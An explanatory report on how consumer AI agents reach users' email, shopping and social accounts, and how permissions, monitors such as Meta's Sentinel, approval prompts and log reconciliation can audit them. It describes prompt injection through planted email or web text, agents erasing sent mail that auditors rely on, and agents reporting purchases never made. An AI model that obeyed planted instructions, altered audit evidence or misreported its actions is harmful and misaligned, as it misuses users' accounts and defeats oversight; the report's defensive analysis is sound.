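# Auditing what consumer AI agents do in users' signed-in email, shopping and social accounts

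## How does an AI agent get into a user's accounts, and what does it mean to audit it?

A consumer AI agent is an AI system that an individual can sign up for and that can act on that person's behalf, such as by sending an email or placing an order, as well as answer questions. ABC News' *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy* (2026) explains that a chatbot can help someone draft an email, while an agent can in theory receive a colleague's message, work out a reply and send it on its own. To act in a user's email, shopping or social accounts, the agent needs access to them, and someone may later need to find out what it did there.

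Several large companies now offer such agents. Meta launched Muse in the US on 8 September 2026. People give it tasks in its own app or in WhatsApp, and it runs on a dedicated machine in Meta's cloud with a browser the user can watch, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026). OpenAI followed on 29 September with dots. *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that each dot also has a cloud computer and a browser, and can connect to more than 4,000 apps. On 2 December OpenAI extended dots to ChatGPT Plus, a paid plan for individuals. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* suggests, for example, that a dot could notice that a television the user bought is now $300 cheaper and start a refund request once the user approves. Anthropic's Claude can also work in connected accounts, and Perplexity builds an agent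 into its web browser, Comet.

More than 10 million people in the US and Canada set up Muse accounts in its first month and a half, according to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026). The figure doesn't show how many of them gave the agent access to their email. Those who did will often not be watching what it does, because Muse keeps working after they close the app.

### Four ways into an account

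An agent can reach an account through a connector, a signed-in browser, a stored login or an app on the user's computer, and many products combine these. The routes differ in who holds the credential (the password, token or cookie that opens the account), whether the account platform learns that an agent is involved, and how the user revokes the agent's access.

A connector links an agent to an account through the platform's programming interface, the set of commands that a service such as Gmail offers to outside programs. According to OpenAI's *Connected apps in ChatGPT*, the user usually picks an app in the settings, installs the plugin that contains it, signs in to the account, reviews the permissions that ChatGPT requests, and completes any authorisation the platform requires. The platform then typically issues an access token, a credential that lets the outside program use the account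 without the password. Many connectors now follow a shared standard, the Model Context Protocol, which the think tank New America compares to a USB-C plug in *AI Agents and Memory*.

The agent provider holds the token. Meta, for example, keeps Muse's credentials on each user's assigned virtual machine. The platform knows which program it gave the token to, so it can tell the connector's requests from the user's own clicks. It may also learn much more, since OpenAI warns that a connected app can receive relevant parts of the conversation, along with the user's IP address and device information. The user can usually disconnect the agent through either the provider or the platform. ChatGPT has a setting for disconnecting an app, and on the platform's side, Meta's *Manage your Manus AI connection in Accounts Center* explains how Facebook users can disconnect Manus, another company's agent.

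Where no connector exists, an agent can use the website as a person would. The technology site tbreak reports that Muse opens a browser when a service has no public programming interface, and that the user supplies the login. After login, the site stores a small file called a cookie in the browser and treats later requests that carry the cookie as coming from the user. Whoever controls that browser can therefore act as the user until the session ends.

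Sometimes the agent works in the user's own browser, as ChatGPT's extension for Chrome does, and uses the logins already there. OpenAI keeps both the browser inside its desktop app and its cloud browser separate from the user's usual one. The cloud browser has no access to the user's open tabs, saved passwords or existing sign-ins, according to OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*, so the user has to sign in to accounts there.

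Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT signs in to your accounts now and stays signed in* describes how the agent has signed in to users' accounts since 25 August 2026. When the agent reaches a login page, it stops and shows a form. A separate AI model first checks where the data would go and whether the page looks like phishing. The user then types the username, the password and, if the site requires one, a two-factor code. OpenAI says that these go straight to the remote browser, that the model never receives them and that the company does not store them. However, the login cookie stays on a computer at OpenAI and gives access to the account without the password or second factor until it expires.

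What the platform learns in this case is much less certain. It receives requests from a browser with a valid cookie, which is also what it receives when the user is at the keyboard. Some agents add a sign of their own. AI Agent Index's *ChatGPT Agent*, an entry in a public database of agents, concerns OpenAI's 2025 product and notes that its requests could carry a cryptographic signature next to a label resembling that of ordinary Chrome. A site that checked the signature could recognise the agent, and a site that read only the label could not. (Amazon has sued Perplexity over, among other things, whether Comet must identify itself.)

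Users can sign ChatGPT's cloud browser out of a site by clearing that site's data in ChatGPT's settings. Many large platforms also have a security page for ending sessions on other devices, which should end the agent's session too, so Notebookcheck's claim that this cannot be done from the website is probably too strong as a general rule. Shutting the laptop does not end the session, because the cloud browser keeps running.

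A user can also give the agent a login to store or use when needed. The crudest method is to paste a password into the chat, which OpenAI tells people never to do. A provider can instead store the password where the model cannot read it. Meta promises this for Muse in *Introducing Muse* (2026), including for passwords that a user types into the agent's browser. Some services issue an API key, a long string that programs use as a password. Anyone who obtains the key can use it until the user deletes it from the service.

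Password managers now offer a tidier way to sign agents in. 1Password, which stores logins in an encrypted vault, is bringing out connections for Muse and for Grok Bot, SpaceXSI's agent, and lists Claude and OpenAI's dots among the agents it works with. *Claude can now enter all your passwords for you* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported the arrangement for Claude in July. At a sign-in page, the agent identifies itself to 1Password with a digital key and requests a login. The user sees which login the agent is requesting and why. If the user approves, 1Password fills in the password or one-time code and removes it once the website accepts it, so the agent cannot read it or use it again.

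Here the user's vault holds the credential, and the password manager can identify the request for it as coming from an agent. The website may be unable to, since it receives only a correct password. The protection also ends at sign-in. 1Password warns that an agent may then be able to see information and take actions, depending on the agent and the site. The agent has an ordinary signed-in session, which stays open even if the user refuses its next request for the credential. To end the session, the user has to sign the agent's browser out. Changing the password does this only on sites that close existing sessions when a password changes.

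The last route needs no new login, because an app on the user's own computer can work with whatever is already open there. Particle.news' *OpenAI Lets Codex Drive Mac Apps While Locked* reports that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, can operate Mac apps once the user installs a plugin and grants the Screen Recording permission, which lets a program see the screen, and the Accessibility permission, which lets it control other apps. Codex asks before it uses each new app, though the user can mark an app as always allowed. It can keep working while the screen is off and locked. If one of those apps is a messaging program, Codex can read the conversations on the screen. Another Mac permission, Full Disk Access, lets a program read stored files, including the saved history of Apple's Messages.

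End-to-end encryption doesn't stop the agent from reading messages, because it protects them while they travel between devices and, as New America points out, the agent reads the text after decryption. The messaging company sees only the user's usual device, so it has little reason to suspect an agent. Users can withdraw access by switching off the permissions in the computer's settings or removing the app, but neither step recalls text the app has already sent to its provider.

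### Text that the agent mistakes for an instruction

All of these routes expose the agent to text written by strangers. A language model receives both the user's request and the contents of an email as text, and it has no fully reliable way to tell them apart. In a prompt injection attack, someone exploits this by placing text in an email, web page or message that the agent wrongly treats as an instruction. New America describes a case known as Echoleak, in which a prompt hidden in an email caused an agent to leak private information. Shopping agents face the same danger on the open web. In CBS News' *AI "agents" can do your shopping. Should you let them?*, startup founder Bretton Auerbach gave the example of a fake shop with large text on its page instructing visitors to paste in a credit card number.

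Hiding passwords from the model does not solve this problem, because the agent is already signed in and the attacker doesn't need the password. The resulting email or order goes out with the user's valid credentials, and in the platform's records it can look like the user's own choice. OpenAI says it tests for prompt injection and that its safeguards do not remove every risk.

### Permission, monitoring, logging and auditing

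Product pages tend to describe all four with the same words, such as "control" and "safety", but a product can have three of them and lack the fourth.

Permission is what the agent may do. The user mostly sets it in advance, for instance by letting Muse read mail but not send it. ChatGPT's settings for connected apps range from always asking to allowing all actions, where OpenAI offers that option.

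Monitoring means checking the agent while it acts. Meta has a second agent, Sentinel, that must approve anything Muse sends to the internet. Users also do some of the monitoring through approval prompts, which ask them to confirm an action before the agent takes it. In ChatGPT, the prompt describes the app and the proposed action. According to OpenAI, the user can decline, allow the action once, or allow it along with future low-risk actions in the same account. If the user chooses the third option, later actions of that kind can go ahead without a prompt.

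Logging means keeping a record, which can be complete even if no one reads it. Meta promises users of Muse a "complete audit trail" that covers the agent's past and planned actions. For business customers, OpenAI logs every call that ChatGPT makes to a connected app. This report counts both as action logs, whatever the companies call them.

To audit an agent, someone other than the agent compares the record of its actions with what the user allowed. Suppose an action log shows that the agent emailed the user's landlord at 2 p.m. To judge whether it should have sent the email, the auditor also needs the permissions in force at that time, the user's original request and the answer to any approval prompt. The agent must not audit itself because if it misunderstood a request, it is likely to misunderstand it again on review, and if it followed a planted instruction, it may still be following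 it.

An auditor cannot find actions missing from an agent's log by reading the log alone, so the auditor also compares it with the platform's own record, such as the sent folder or order history. This process is known as reconciliation. If an order in the shop's history is missing from the action log, either the log has a gap or the user or an intruder placed the order. A logged purchase with no matching order at the shop may be one that the agent reported but never completed.

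### One errand and everyone it touches

Suppose a user tells an agent to find last spring's receipt for a water filter, order the same filter again, and let a friend know it is coming. The task involves the user and the agent provider from the start, and soon also several account platforms, a payment firm, a seller and the friend.

The agent starts by searching the mailbox for the receipt through a connector. It opens a few messages and finds the model number. The email platform can record that the provider's program used its token, but the mailbox looks much as it did before, since reading leaves no sent message. If one of the opened emails contains planted instructions, the agent reads them at this step.

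The shop has no connector, so the agent opens its browser and requests the login from the user's password manager. Once the user approves, the agent puts a filter in the basket and shows a prompt with the item and the price, which the user also approves. A payment firm then handles the payment. Tom's Guide's *Meta just launched an AI that can actually run your life online* explains that for Muse this can be Link, a service of the payments company Stripe, which generates a single-use card number so that the agent never has the real one. The shop records the order under the user's name, and the payment firm records an amount and a merchant.

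Finally, the agent writes the message in a social account, and the friend sees it under the user's name. The friend never signed up for an agent and may not know that one wrote the text. An agent's mistake can still harm people in that position, as well as the user whose name is on the message. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a US advocacy group, warned when Muse launched that such systems could "damage someone's reputation" or leak medical information, Fast Company Middle East reported.

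Now suppose that two filters arrive, but the user remembers approving one. The agent may have clicked twice, the user may have overlooked the quantity in the prompt, or the warehouse may have packed the wrong box. The shop's order history shows the number ordered, and the payment firm has a record of the amount charged. Only the agent provider is likely to know what the prompt displayed and which clicks followed. The friend has the only copy of the message that neither the user nor the agent can easily alter. No single party holds all of these records. The user can ask for most of them, but was not watching when the agent acted.

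The comparison is even weaker when one company fills two of the roles. Meta provides Muse and also runs Instagram and WhatsApp. If Muse sends the message through either one, the action log and the platform record both come from Meta, so comparing them no longer provides an independent check.

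## What do the permissions allow, and how narrowly can a user set them?

When an agent uses a connector, the scopes attached to its access token set the outer limit of what it can do in the account. A scope is a named set of operations, such as reading mail or sending it. The account platform decides which scopes exist, the agent provider picks from that list, and the user accepts or refuses the provider's choice. An agent working in a signed-in browser is not limited by scopes, so it can do nearly anything the user could do by hand.

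### Granting and withdrawing a scope

Most large platforms handle connectors with a standard called OAuth 2.0. The agent provider registers its program with the platform and declares the permissions it wants, called scopes. When the user connects the account, the browser opens a consent screen on the platform's own site, which names the program and briefly describes each scope, such as "Send email on your behalf". Google often lets the user grant only some of the scopes, although the agent may not work without all of them. The user cannot edit a scope, for instance to let the agent email only one person.

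If the user agrees, the platform issues an access token and checks later requests against its scopes. Access tokens tend to expire quickly (Google's last about an hour), so the platform usually also issues a refresh token, which the provider exchanges for new access tokens without asking the user again. South, Marro and colleagues (2025) note in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* that continued access while the user is away was a key requirement behind OAuth. Such access lets an agent work overnight, but it also means that a single approval can authorise an email the agent sends months later.

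The refresh token stops working once the user disconnects the agent in the platform's settings. Google also cancels refresh tokens with Gmail scopes when the user changes the account password. Neither step recalls an email the agent has sent or deletes mail the provider has already copied.

### Email permissions in Gmail and Outlook

Google publishes a list of Gmail's scopes with a short description of each. These are the five that matter most for an agent:

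| Gmail scope | Read mail | Write drafts | Send mail | Delete mail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `gmail.readonly` | Yes | No | No | No |
| `gmail.send` | No | No | Yes | No |
| `gmail.compose` | Drafts only | Yes | Yes | Drafts only |
| `gmail.modify` | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, through the trash |
| Full access | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, permanently |

Google tells developers to request full access only if their program must delete mail immediately, bypassing the trash. However, a program also needs full access if it connects through IMAP, SMTP or POP3, the older protocols that ordinary mail programs use, according to Google's *Restricted Scopes*.

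None of Gmail's scopes allows drafting without sending. Google's *Method*, the reference page for the command that creates a draft, lists compose, modify and full access as the scopes that permit it, and all three also permit sending. Google has a narrower compose scope for add-ons, which works only while the user is interacting with the add-on, but it also permits sending. A user who wants an agent to write drafts but never send them therefore relies on the agent's provider not to send email, even though the token allows it.

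Subscribers to Claude's Pro and Max plans, among others, can set up Google's own Gmail connector for agents. It has a tool for creating drafts but none for sending or deleting, yet the setup instructions call for the readonly and compose scopes. Without a send tool, the agent can't send mail through the connector. But the same instructions have the user switch on Gmail's ordinary programming interface, so any program that obtained the token could probably send mail through that interface. An auditor therefore has to check what an agent's token allowed, even if the agent had no send tool.

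Microsoft's ReadWrite permission for mail covers reading, creating, updating and deleting, while sending requires a separate permission, Mail.Send. An Outlook user can therefore let an agent draft mail without letting it send, which a Gmail user cannot do. But the permission to create a draft also allows the agent to delete mail.

Some permissions also let an agent change the mailbox that an auditor would later rely on. With modify or full access, an agent can remove a message it sent from Gmail's sent folder. Gmail's insert scope lets a program add emails to the mailbox. *Mail-Advanced.ReadWrite*, a page from an unofficial copy of Microsoft's permission list, describes a permission that requires an administrator's consent and allows changes to the contents of emails that are no longer drafts. Reconciliation compares the action log with the sent folder, so a narrow scope also protects the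 audit evidence.

Google advises developers to request the narrowest scope that will do the job, but some tasks have no single narrowest scope. Xu (2026), in *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization*, searched Google's and Microsoft's published permission tables for tasks with several minimal sets of permissions, none of which contains another. To list a user's Google Analytics accounts, for example, a program can request a read-only scope that covers 73 commands in three services or an editing scope that covers 148 commands in two. The safer choice depends on whether the user worries more about exposing data or about unwanted changes.

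Xu found no single smallest set of permissions for 3.2% of tasks built from Google's table. The same was true of about 30% of tasks built from Microsoft's table, and a third of those from the part covering personal accounts, though that part produced only 24 tasks. Xu generated the tasks from the tables' structure, so the percentages do not show how often real agents face this choice. Letting the agent choose is also a problem. Six leading AI models, offered a mix of minimal and larger sets, picked a minimal one 99% of the time, but on 22% of the decisions another option was at least as good on all four of Xu's measures of risk.

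### What Google reviews before an app gets in

Google classes four of the five scopes in the table as restricted, and a provider must normally pass a review before offering the public an app that uses them. Under Google's *Restricted scope verification*, the provider first verifies its name, website and privacy policy. It then explains why narrower scopes would not be enough, states the app's type, and supplies a video showing the consent screen and how the app uses each scope. If the app can access the data from or through an outside server, as a cloud agent does, an assessor approved by Google must also examine its security at least once a year. According to Google's *Security Assessment*, the purpose is to verify that the app can handle data securely and delete it when the user asks.

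None of the published steps checks the emails an agent sent against what its users asked for. The provider makes the video, so it shows the agent working as intended. An agent with excellent encryption could pass and still write to the wrong person. `gmail.send` is the only scope in the table outside the restricted class. Google classes it as sensitive, so it gets a lighter review without the security assessment. That makes sense if the danger is a leak of stored mail, because a program that can only send cannot read the mailbox, but sending is the operation through which an agent affects other people.

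Google's developer rules go further than its review, requiring developers to protect against prompt injection. One example Google gives of how to request access is asking users to confirm an agent's tool calls. Google is stricter about messages in the Workspace Marketplace, a shop for business apps, where it bans apps that send them without letting the user confirm the content and recipients. It is unclear how the first rule fits with agent settings that let users turn such confirmations off.

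Google can also require a developer to prove, for instance through an audit, that it follows Google's user data policies. Those policies bar the developer's staff from reading a user's mail unless the user agrees to let them view specific messages, or the purpose is security, legal compliance or work on anonymised totals. This protects privacy, but it also prevents the developer from routinely having employees read a sample of the emails its agent sent.

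Some connectors are never reviewed. Google exempts programs that are still in testing, and those used only by their developer and a few people the developer knows. Google's own Gmail connector appears to fall under these exemptions, because its instructions have users register their own program and, in the set-up for external users, add themselves as testers. Muse can also write a connector itself if the service has a programming interface. *How We Built Safety Into Muse*, by Meta's Tarek Sheasha (2026), presents this as a way to reach services that Meta has not covered.

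### Social accounts

The official interfaces of the large social networks let outside programs do much less with a personal account than Gmail's does. In 2018 Meta withdrew the permission that let these programs post to a personal Facebook profile. Its publishing interface serves Pages, which represent businesses, organisations and public figures. On Instagram, outside programs can publish posts and answer comments and messages for professional accounts, which include creator and business accounts. In December 2024 Meta closed the interface that let them read ordinary personal accounts. An individual can switch to a creator account for free, but may not want to do so just to get help with messages from friends.

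X, formerly Twitter, lets outside programs act in personal accounts. It has separate scopes for reading posts, writing posts, reading direct messages and sending them. The scope for writing posts also covers deleting them, so any token that lets an agent post also lets it delete the user's old posts. No scope limits an agent to replying to one named person.

If a platform's official interface does not cover personal accounts, users cannot give an outside agent a narrow permission, and the agent has to work through a signed-in browser or an app on the user's computer. In the browser, it can read private conversations, change the profile and follow or block people, even if the user only wanted it to post a birthday greeting on a friend's page. The platform's terms may forbid using an agent this way, but the login does not limit what the agent can do.

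Meta's own agent, Muse, has another option because Meta built connectors for it to services including Instagram and Facebook, according to Sheasha. Whether Muse may use people's private messages is in dispute. Meta also makes exceptions for other agents, as we can see from its help page on disconnecting Manus from Facebook.

### Shops

Shops have been slower to give agents an official way to order. OpenAI and the payments company Stripe introduced the Agentic Commerce Protocol in September 2025, and Google and Shopify followed with the Universal Commerce Protocol in January 2026. Both define how an agent sends a participating shop the items, delivery address and means of payment. The shop then accepts or rejects the order, and the agent doesn't have to browse the user's account. Amazon's interfaces for outside programs have mainly served sellers, advertisers and business buyers, so an outside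 agent shopping from a personal Amazon account has generally had to use the website.

An agent signed in to a user's shopping account may have access to home addresses, including those of relatives who received gifts, and to saved cards that it can charge without seeing the full number. The order history can reveal a medical condition or a pregnancy. The agent can also cancel an order, start a return or sign up for a subscription. Some shops ask for the password or the card's security code again before sending goods to a new address, but shops do not usually offer a login that only allows browsing.

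South and colleagues illustrate this problem with a flight booking. If the user pastes a card number into the chat and tells the agent to keep to a budget, the limit depends on how reliable the model is and how well it resists attack. They recommend authorising the agent at a booking service that stores the card and enforces a spending limit, which holds even if someone tricks the agent.

### Reply only to my landlord, never delete anything, spend nothing

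Suppose a user gives these three instructions to an agent connected to Gmail.

Scopes can enforce the ban on deletion. If the agent's token carries only `gmail.readonly` and `gmail.send`, the agent can use it to read and answer the landlord's email but not to delete anything. Outlook's `Mail.Read` and `Mail.Send` set the same limits. The user gets this protection only if the provider requests just those two scopes. A provider whose agent also archives and labels mail needs `gmail.modify`, which lets the agent move messages to the trash. The ban then depends on the agent's own settings, as it always does when the agent works in a signed-in browser.

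No Gmail or Outlook scope can restrict an agent to emailing only the user's landlord, because none of them has a field for a recipient. The provider could enforce that rule with ordinary software between the model and the mailbox that rejects messages to anyone else. The software would have to check every address on the outgoing email, including copies. An incoming email can also set a reply address that differs from the sender's, so a reply to the landlord's message does not necessarily go to the landlord. A more common setting makes the agent ask before it sends, which leaves the user to check the address in each approval prompt. Telling the agent the rule is weaker still, because the agent may misunderstand it or follow a planted instruction instead.

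`gmail.readonly` lets the agent read the whole mailbox, though the user probably also assumes that it will read only the landlord's emails. A careful user could have Gmail forward the landlord's messages to a second mailbox and connect the agent to that one. The agent would then never see the bank's emails, and anything it deleted would still exist in the original account. It could still email anyone, but only from the second address.

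An agent with no card and no access to shops can still break a "spend nothing" limit by email, even though the mail scopes contain no command for paying. For example, the landlord might write that the boiler needs a new part and ask whether to add the $300 to next month's rent. If the agent replies "Yes, please go ahead", it has committed the user's money in an email to a permitted recipient. No scope limits what a message may promise, and a setting that blocks purchases would not catch the reply. To catch it, the user would have to read the reply before it goes out.

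The agent could also send the landlord 30 replies in one night without breaking any of the three rules. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 89 sources and identified two main unresolved gaps, which were limiting accumulated actions and checking each action at the moment the agent attempts it. To prevent abuse and large-scale data extraction, Google caps how heavily a program can use Gmail's interface, but a user cannot lower those caps to two emails a day.

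### Permissions with recipients, amounts and time limits

A scope can allow an agent to transfer money, but it cannot limit the agent to sending Bob $100. *Beyond OAuth* (Sharma, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) argues that agents that rely on such scopes will always have more power than their tasks require.

*RFC 9396*, an internet standard that the Internet Engineering Task Force published in May 2023, narrows the gap by adding a field to OAuth requests that specifies what a permission covers. A program can use it to ask for permission to transfer 45 euros to one merchant, or to read one directory and write to one file. A mail permission could similarly include the landlord's address and an expiry date. Gmail would first have to define those details, show them to the user and check them each time the agent sends something. Gmail's published scopes have no such fields.

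Sharma and colleagues object that some details cannot be filled in beforehand. If the user says "pay a quarter of my Citi balance using my Chase account", the amount is unknown until the agent has looked up the balance. Their alternative, PAuth, treats the task itself as the permission. Each service receives the task and uses a language model to work out which request it should expect. Here, Chase would expect a payment to Citi of one quarter of the balance Citi reports. Citi digitally signs the balance so that the agent cannot alter it. If the balance is $400, Chase accepts a payment of $100. A request for $101, or for $100 to someone else, goes to the user for a decision.

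In the team's tests, PAuth accepted all 100 legitimate tasks and blocked all 634 requests in which the researchers had changed details such as the recipient or the amount. The researchers built the benchmark themselves by extending an existing one, and they assumed that the user's wording was unambiguous. "Sort things out with my landlord" would not meet that condition, though "Reply to my landlord's question about Tuesday" might. PAuth also requires every participating service to run a language model and see the user's task, so a bank might learn why the user is making a payment.

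A simpler approach is to work out which permissions each task needs and issue only those. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) tested this and concluded that it is feasible. An agent cannot misuse a credential it never receives, however capable or evasive it is. But the method can grant only the permissions that the platform offers. For the landlord task in Gmail, even the smallest set of permissions that lets the agent reply also lets it email anyone.

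### Tokens that name both the user and the agent

Other proposals aim mainly to show who acted. When an agent browses with the user's login, the platform can identify only the user. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) calls this impersonation and recommends an access token that identifies both the user who delegated the authority and the agent that exercises it. Such a token would let the platform record from the first request that an agent was acting, but it would not narrow the permission.

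South and colleagues combine the two aims. In their design, one token identifies the user and another identifies the agent, and the agent's token can include its known limitations. The user then signs a delegation token that refers to both. This token specifies when the agent's authority expires or how to revoke it, and can include limits on the task and an address for logging what the agent does. A shop could use these tokens to check who sent the agent and what it was allowed to do before accepting an order.

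Permissions get more complicated when agents pass work to other agents. *AI Identity* (2026) points out that OAuth assumes a person who is present to consent and a single handover from one program to one service. If a user's agent hires a second agent to compare prices and a third to place the order, the shop needs to know the whole chain. The review notes that no standard format exists for recording it.

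Standardisation is at an early stage. Anyone can submit a draft to the IETF, and drafts lapse after six months unless renewed. *OAuth 2.0 Extension* (Thilina and Dissanayaka, 2025), which proposed that users consent to a named agent, expired in February 2026. *AAuth* (Rosenberg and White, 2025), which proposed another way for agents to obtain tokens, expired in April. *OAuth Profile for Delegated AI Agent Authorization* (Kumar, 2026), dated August 2026, is still current. It covers consent and the narrowing of authority as it is delegated, but leaves out budgets and the storage of audit records.

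*AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) has got further, because an IETF working group has adopted the draft. Employees of OpenAI, Amazon's cloud business and the identity company Okta helped write it. It mostly explains how to combine existing standards. It advises against long-lived API keys and says each agent should have its own identifier and short-lived credentials, which must never be exposed to the language model. Adoption means the group will work on the text, but it does not oblige Gmail or Instagram to offer anything new.

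### Will people read longer consent screens?

More precise permissions could give users more to read, and many already click through permission requests. South and colleagues warn of "prompt fatigue", in which users grant requests without reviewing them. Sharma and colleagues raise the same objection to asking users to confirm every step, because users who face a stream of technical requests switch on automatic approval. Xu recommends showing the person approving a permission the alternatives to it, which would add more text.

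South and colleagues suggest letting people state their limits in ordinary language. A user might write that an agent can work in the folders for one project but must stay out of the financial ones. A language model turns this into formal rules, the user reviews and corrects them, and conventional software enforces them. South and colleagues reject the simpler option of having the model interpret the sentence afresh each time, because "sensitive data" can mean different things in different contexts. Their method still depends on the user noticing when the model gets the rules wrong. PAuth's designers similarly assume that the user carefully reviews every task before submitting it.

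A narrower permission need not take longer to read. "Can read mail from your landlord, can reply to your landlord, cannot delete" is about as short as Google's description of `gmail.modify`, and it repeats what the user has just asked for. A provider could already put that sentence on its own settings page. But until the mail platform can check the recipient, the access token would not enforce the first two parts, and the user would have to trust the provider to honor them.

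## Who or what checks the agent while it is acting?

An agent with permission to send email can still send the wrong one, so mistakes need to be caught before the message leaves. Consumer agents are checked as they act by the user, who answers approval prompts, and by the agent provider, which runs a monitor. A monitor is software, often a second AI model, that examines what the agent reads or does and stops anything that looks dangerous. OpenAI's *Operator System Card* describes both checks in the company's first web agent, with confirmation prompts before critical actions and active monitoring for threats. In 2026, providers have shifted much of the checking from the user to the monitor.

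### One email through Muse's checks

Meta's engineers assumed that Muse would make mistakes and might be attacked through the data it reads, and Sheasha describes how they tried to limit the damage. The agent works in the runtime cell, a closed-off part of the user's virtual machine in Meta's cloud. The services that guard it run outside the cell. Even if the agent has full administrator rights inside the cell, it has none over the rest of the machine.

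Suppose the user asks Muse to answer a landlord's email about when a plumber can come. The app passes the request directly to the user's virtual machine, and the agent fetches the landlord's message through the email connector. The agent never receives the real access token. Muse uses surrogate tokens and encrypted vaults instead, according to the Indian news outlet Mathrubhumi.

To write the reply, the agent sends the relevant text to Meta's language model. Separate models and classifiers (programs that sort text into categories, such as safe or suspicious) inspect the model's input and output. If the landlord's email contained a planted instruction, Meta would hope to detect it at this stage.

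The agent then tries to send the reply, which has to pass through Sentinel, Meta's second agent. Axios reports that Sentinel can allow the action, block it or refer it to the user. SiliconANGLE's *Meta debuts its ‘secure by design’ personal AI agent Muse* (2026) explains that Sentinel looks for an existing policy that authorises the action and, if it finds none, prompts the user for approval. Once the user approves, the message goes to the email platform, which delivers it and keeps a copy in the sent folder.

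Users can also give permission in advance, for a particular task, service, transaction or period of time. It is less clear how much Muse can then do without prompting them. Fast Company Middle East writes that Muse checks with the user before sending an email or making a purchase, while TechRepublic's *Meta Launches Muse AI Agent to Run Errands, Book Travel, and Shop* says only that such actions "can require explicit approval". Axios reports that lower-risk tasks go ahead if the user has already authorised them. A routine reply to a landlord could require a check because it is an email, or go ahead as a lower-risk task the user has already authorised.

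The classifiers look for signs of an attack, and Sentinel looks for actions the user has not authorised. The reply offers the plumber Tuesday, but neither check can detect that the user has just made other plans for that day. The user could catch the conflict, but only if the prompt shows the text of the reply.

Meta runs all the automatic checks itself. Gear Live (2026) quotes the company as saying that Sentinel runs on the same machine as Muse but is "kept apart from Muse at the system level". This protects Sentinel from Muse but doesn't make it independent of Meta. Meta vice president David Singleton told Wired that the company could technically look inside users' machines, though its policies forbid it. Meta also pays outsiders to find weaknesses, offering up to $130,000 for a successful prompt injection that affects one user.

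### Meta's Rule of Two

Almost a year before Muse's launch, Meta published a rule for deciding when an agent needs supervision. Under Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- It processes input that may be untrustworthy, such as email from strangers.
- It has access to private data or sensitive systems.
- It can change things or communicate with the outside world.

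An attacker can steal a user's mail through prompt injection only if the planted instruction reaches the agent, the agent has access to the mail, and the agent can send the mail out. A designer can stop the attack by removing any one of these conditions, for instance by letting the agent read only messages from close friends or write only to trusted recipients.

Many useful errands need all three. Meta says an agent doing such an errand should not operate autonomously and needs a person's approval "or another reliable means of validation". This applies to Muse whenever it reads a stranger's email and answers it from the user's inbox. In 2025 Meta preferred human approval and traditional software guardrails, and described oversight agents as a subject for further research. Muse now relies on an oversight agent whenever an action goes ahead under an existing policy. The technology may have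 improved enough to justify this, but the rule doesn't define how reliable a substitute for human approval has to be.

Meta says that following the rule does not protect against an agent's own mistakes, so an agent could comply and still order the wrong size of shoes. Meta also cautions that users may blindly confirm a warning.

### Which actions trigger a prompt, and can the user switch it off?

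OpenAI and Anthropic both publish lists of sensitive actions. The table compares OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT*, which covers connectors, with Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide*, which covers an agent in the user's browser.

| Action | ChatGPT with connected apps | Claude in Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| Sending a message | May need approval | Depends on the mode |
| Buying | May need approval | Forbidden |
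| Posting | Comments may need approval | Depends on the mode |
| Deleting | May need approval | Permanent deletion forbidden |
| Changing settings | Access, sharing and security settings may need approval | Always asks before changing permission settings |

OpenAI says "may" because the outcome also depends on the app, the account and the user's settings, and ChatGPT sometimes refuses an action instead of asking. Users can switch off many of the prompts. On some personal accounts, a prompt includes an "Always allow" button, which lets later actions proceed without asking, except those that OpenAI says need additional safety review. Users cannot make "Allow all actions" the default for every app, but they may be able to choose it for a single app or connected account. *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that US Plus and Pro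 subscribers can approve purchases by dots separately, through ChatGPT Wallet.

Claude in Chrome has three modes. In the manual mode, it asks before each action, though in an older version of the side panel the user can approve a whole plan at once. In the automatic mode, a safety check reviews each action and blocks any that it judges unsafe, and Claude asks the user only when needed. The third mode skips both the prompts and the check. (Anthropic also lists a few actions, such as entering sensitive information into a website, that need the user's permission in every mode. It is unclear how that fits with a mode that never pauses to ask.)

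The automatic mode is now the default in the newer side panel, which Max subscribers already have and Pro subscribers are getting. Unless users change this setting, Claude can send an email in their name without asking first. But Anthropic advises users to stay close, or consider returning to the manual mode, when the work involves money, important files or "messages sent as you".

Google and Perplexity have described similar prompts. In December 2025 Google said its agent in Chrome would ask before completing a purchase, sending a message or signing in with a saved password. It also described a second model that checks each proposed action against the user's goal without seeing the raw web page, so text planted on the page cannot influence it directly. Perplexity said in October 2025 that Comet would ask before sensitive actions such as sending an email or placing an order. Both statements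 are about a year old, and it is unclear whether users can now turn the prompts off.

Companies that make connectors may also encourage users to turn off permission prompts. *Why am I constantly asked to grant permission*, a help page from the audience-research company Audiense, explains how Claude users can change the company's connector from "Always ask" to "Always allow".

### How people answer prompts

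The best recent figures on prompt fatigue, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls approval fatigue, come from coding agents that ask before they run commands on a programmer's computer. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts and start a quarter of interactive sessions with the prompts switched off. Users of Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, approved 97.1% of requests in a sample week and started 13.4% of sessions with prompts off, according to *Introducing “Approve for me” in Kiro* (Giri and Raina, 2026).

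These approval rates don't prove that users are careless, because most of the requests are probably harmless. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the automatic reviewer in OpenAI's coding agent, which doesn't get tired of prompts, approves about 99% of the actions it examines. A more useful measure is how often people refuse an action that they should refuse.

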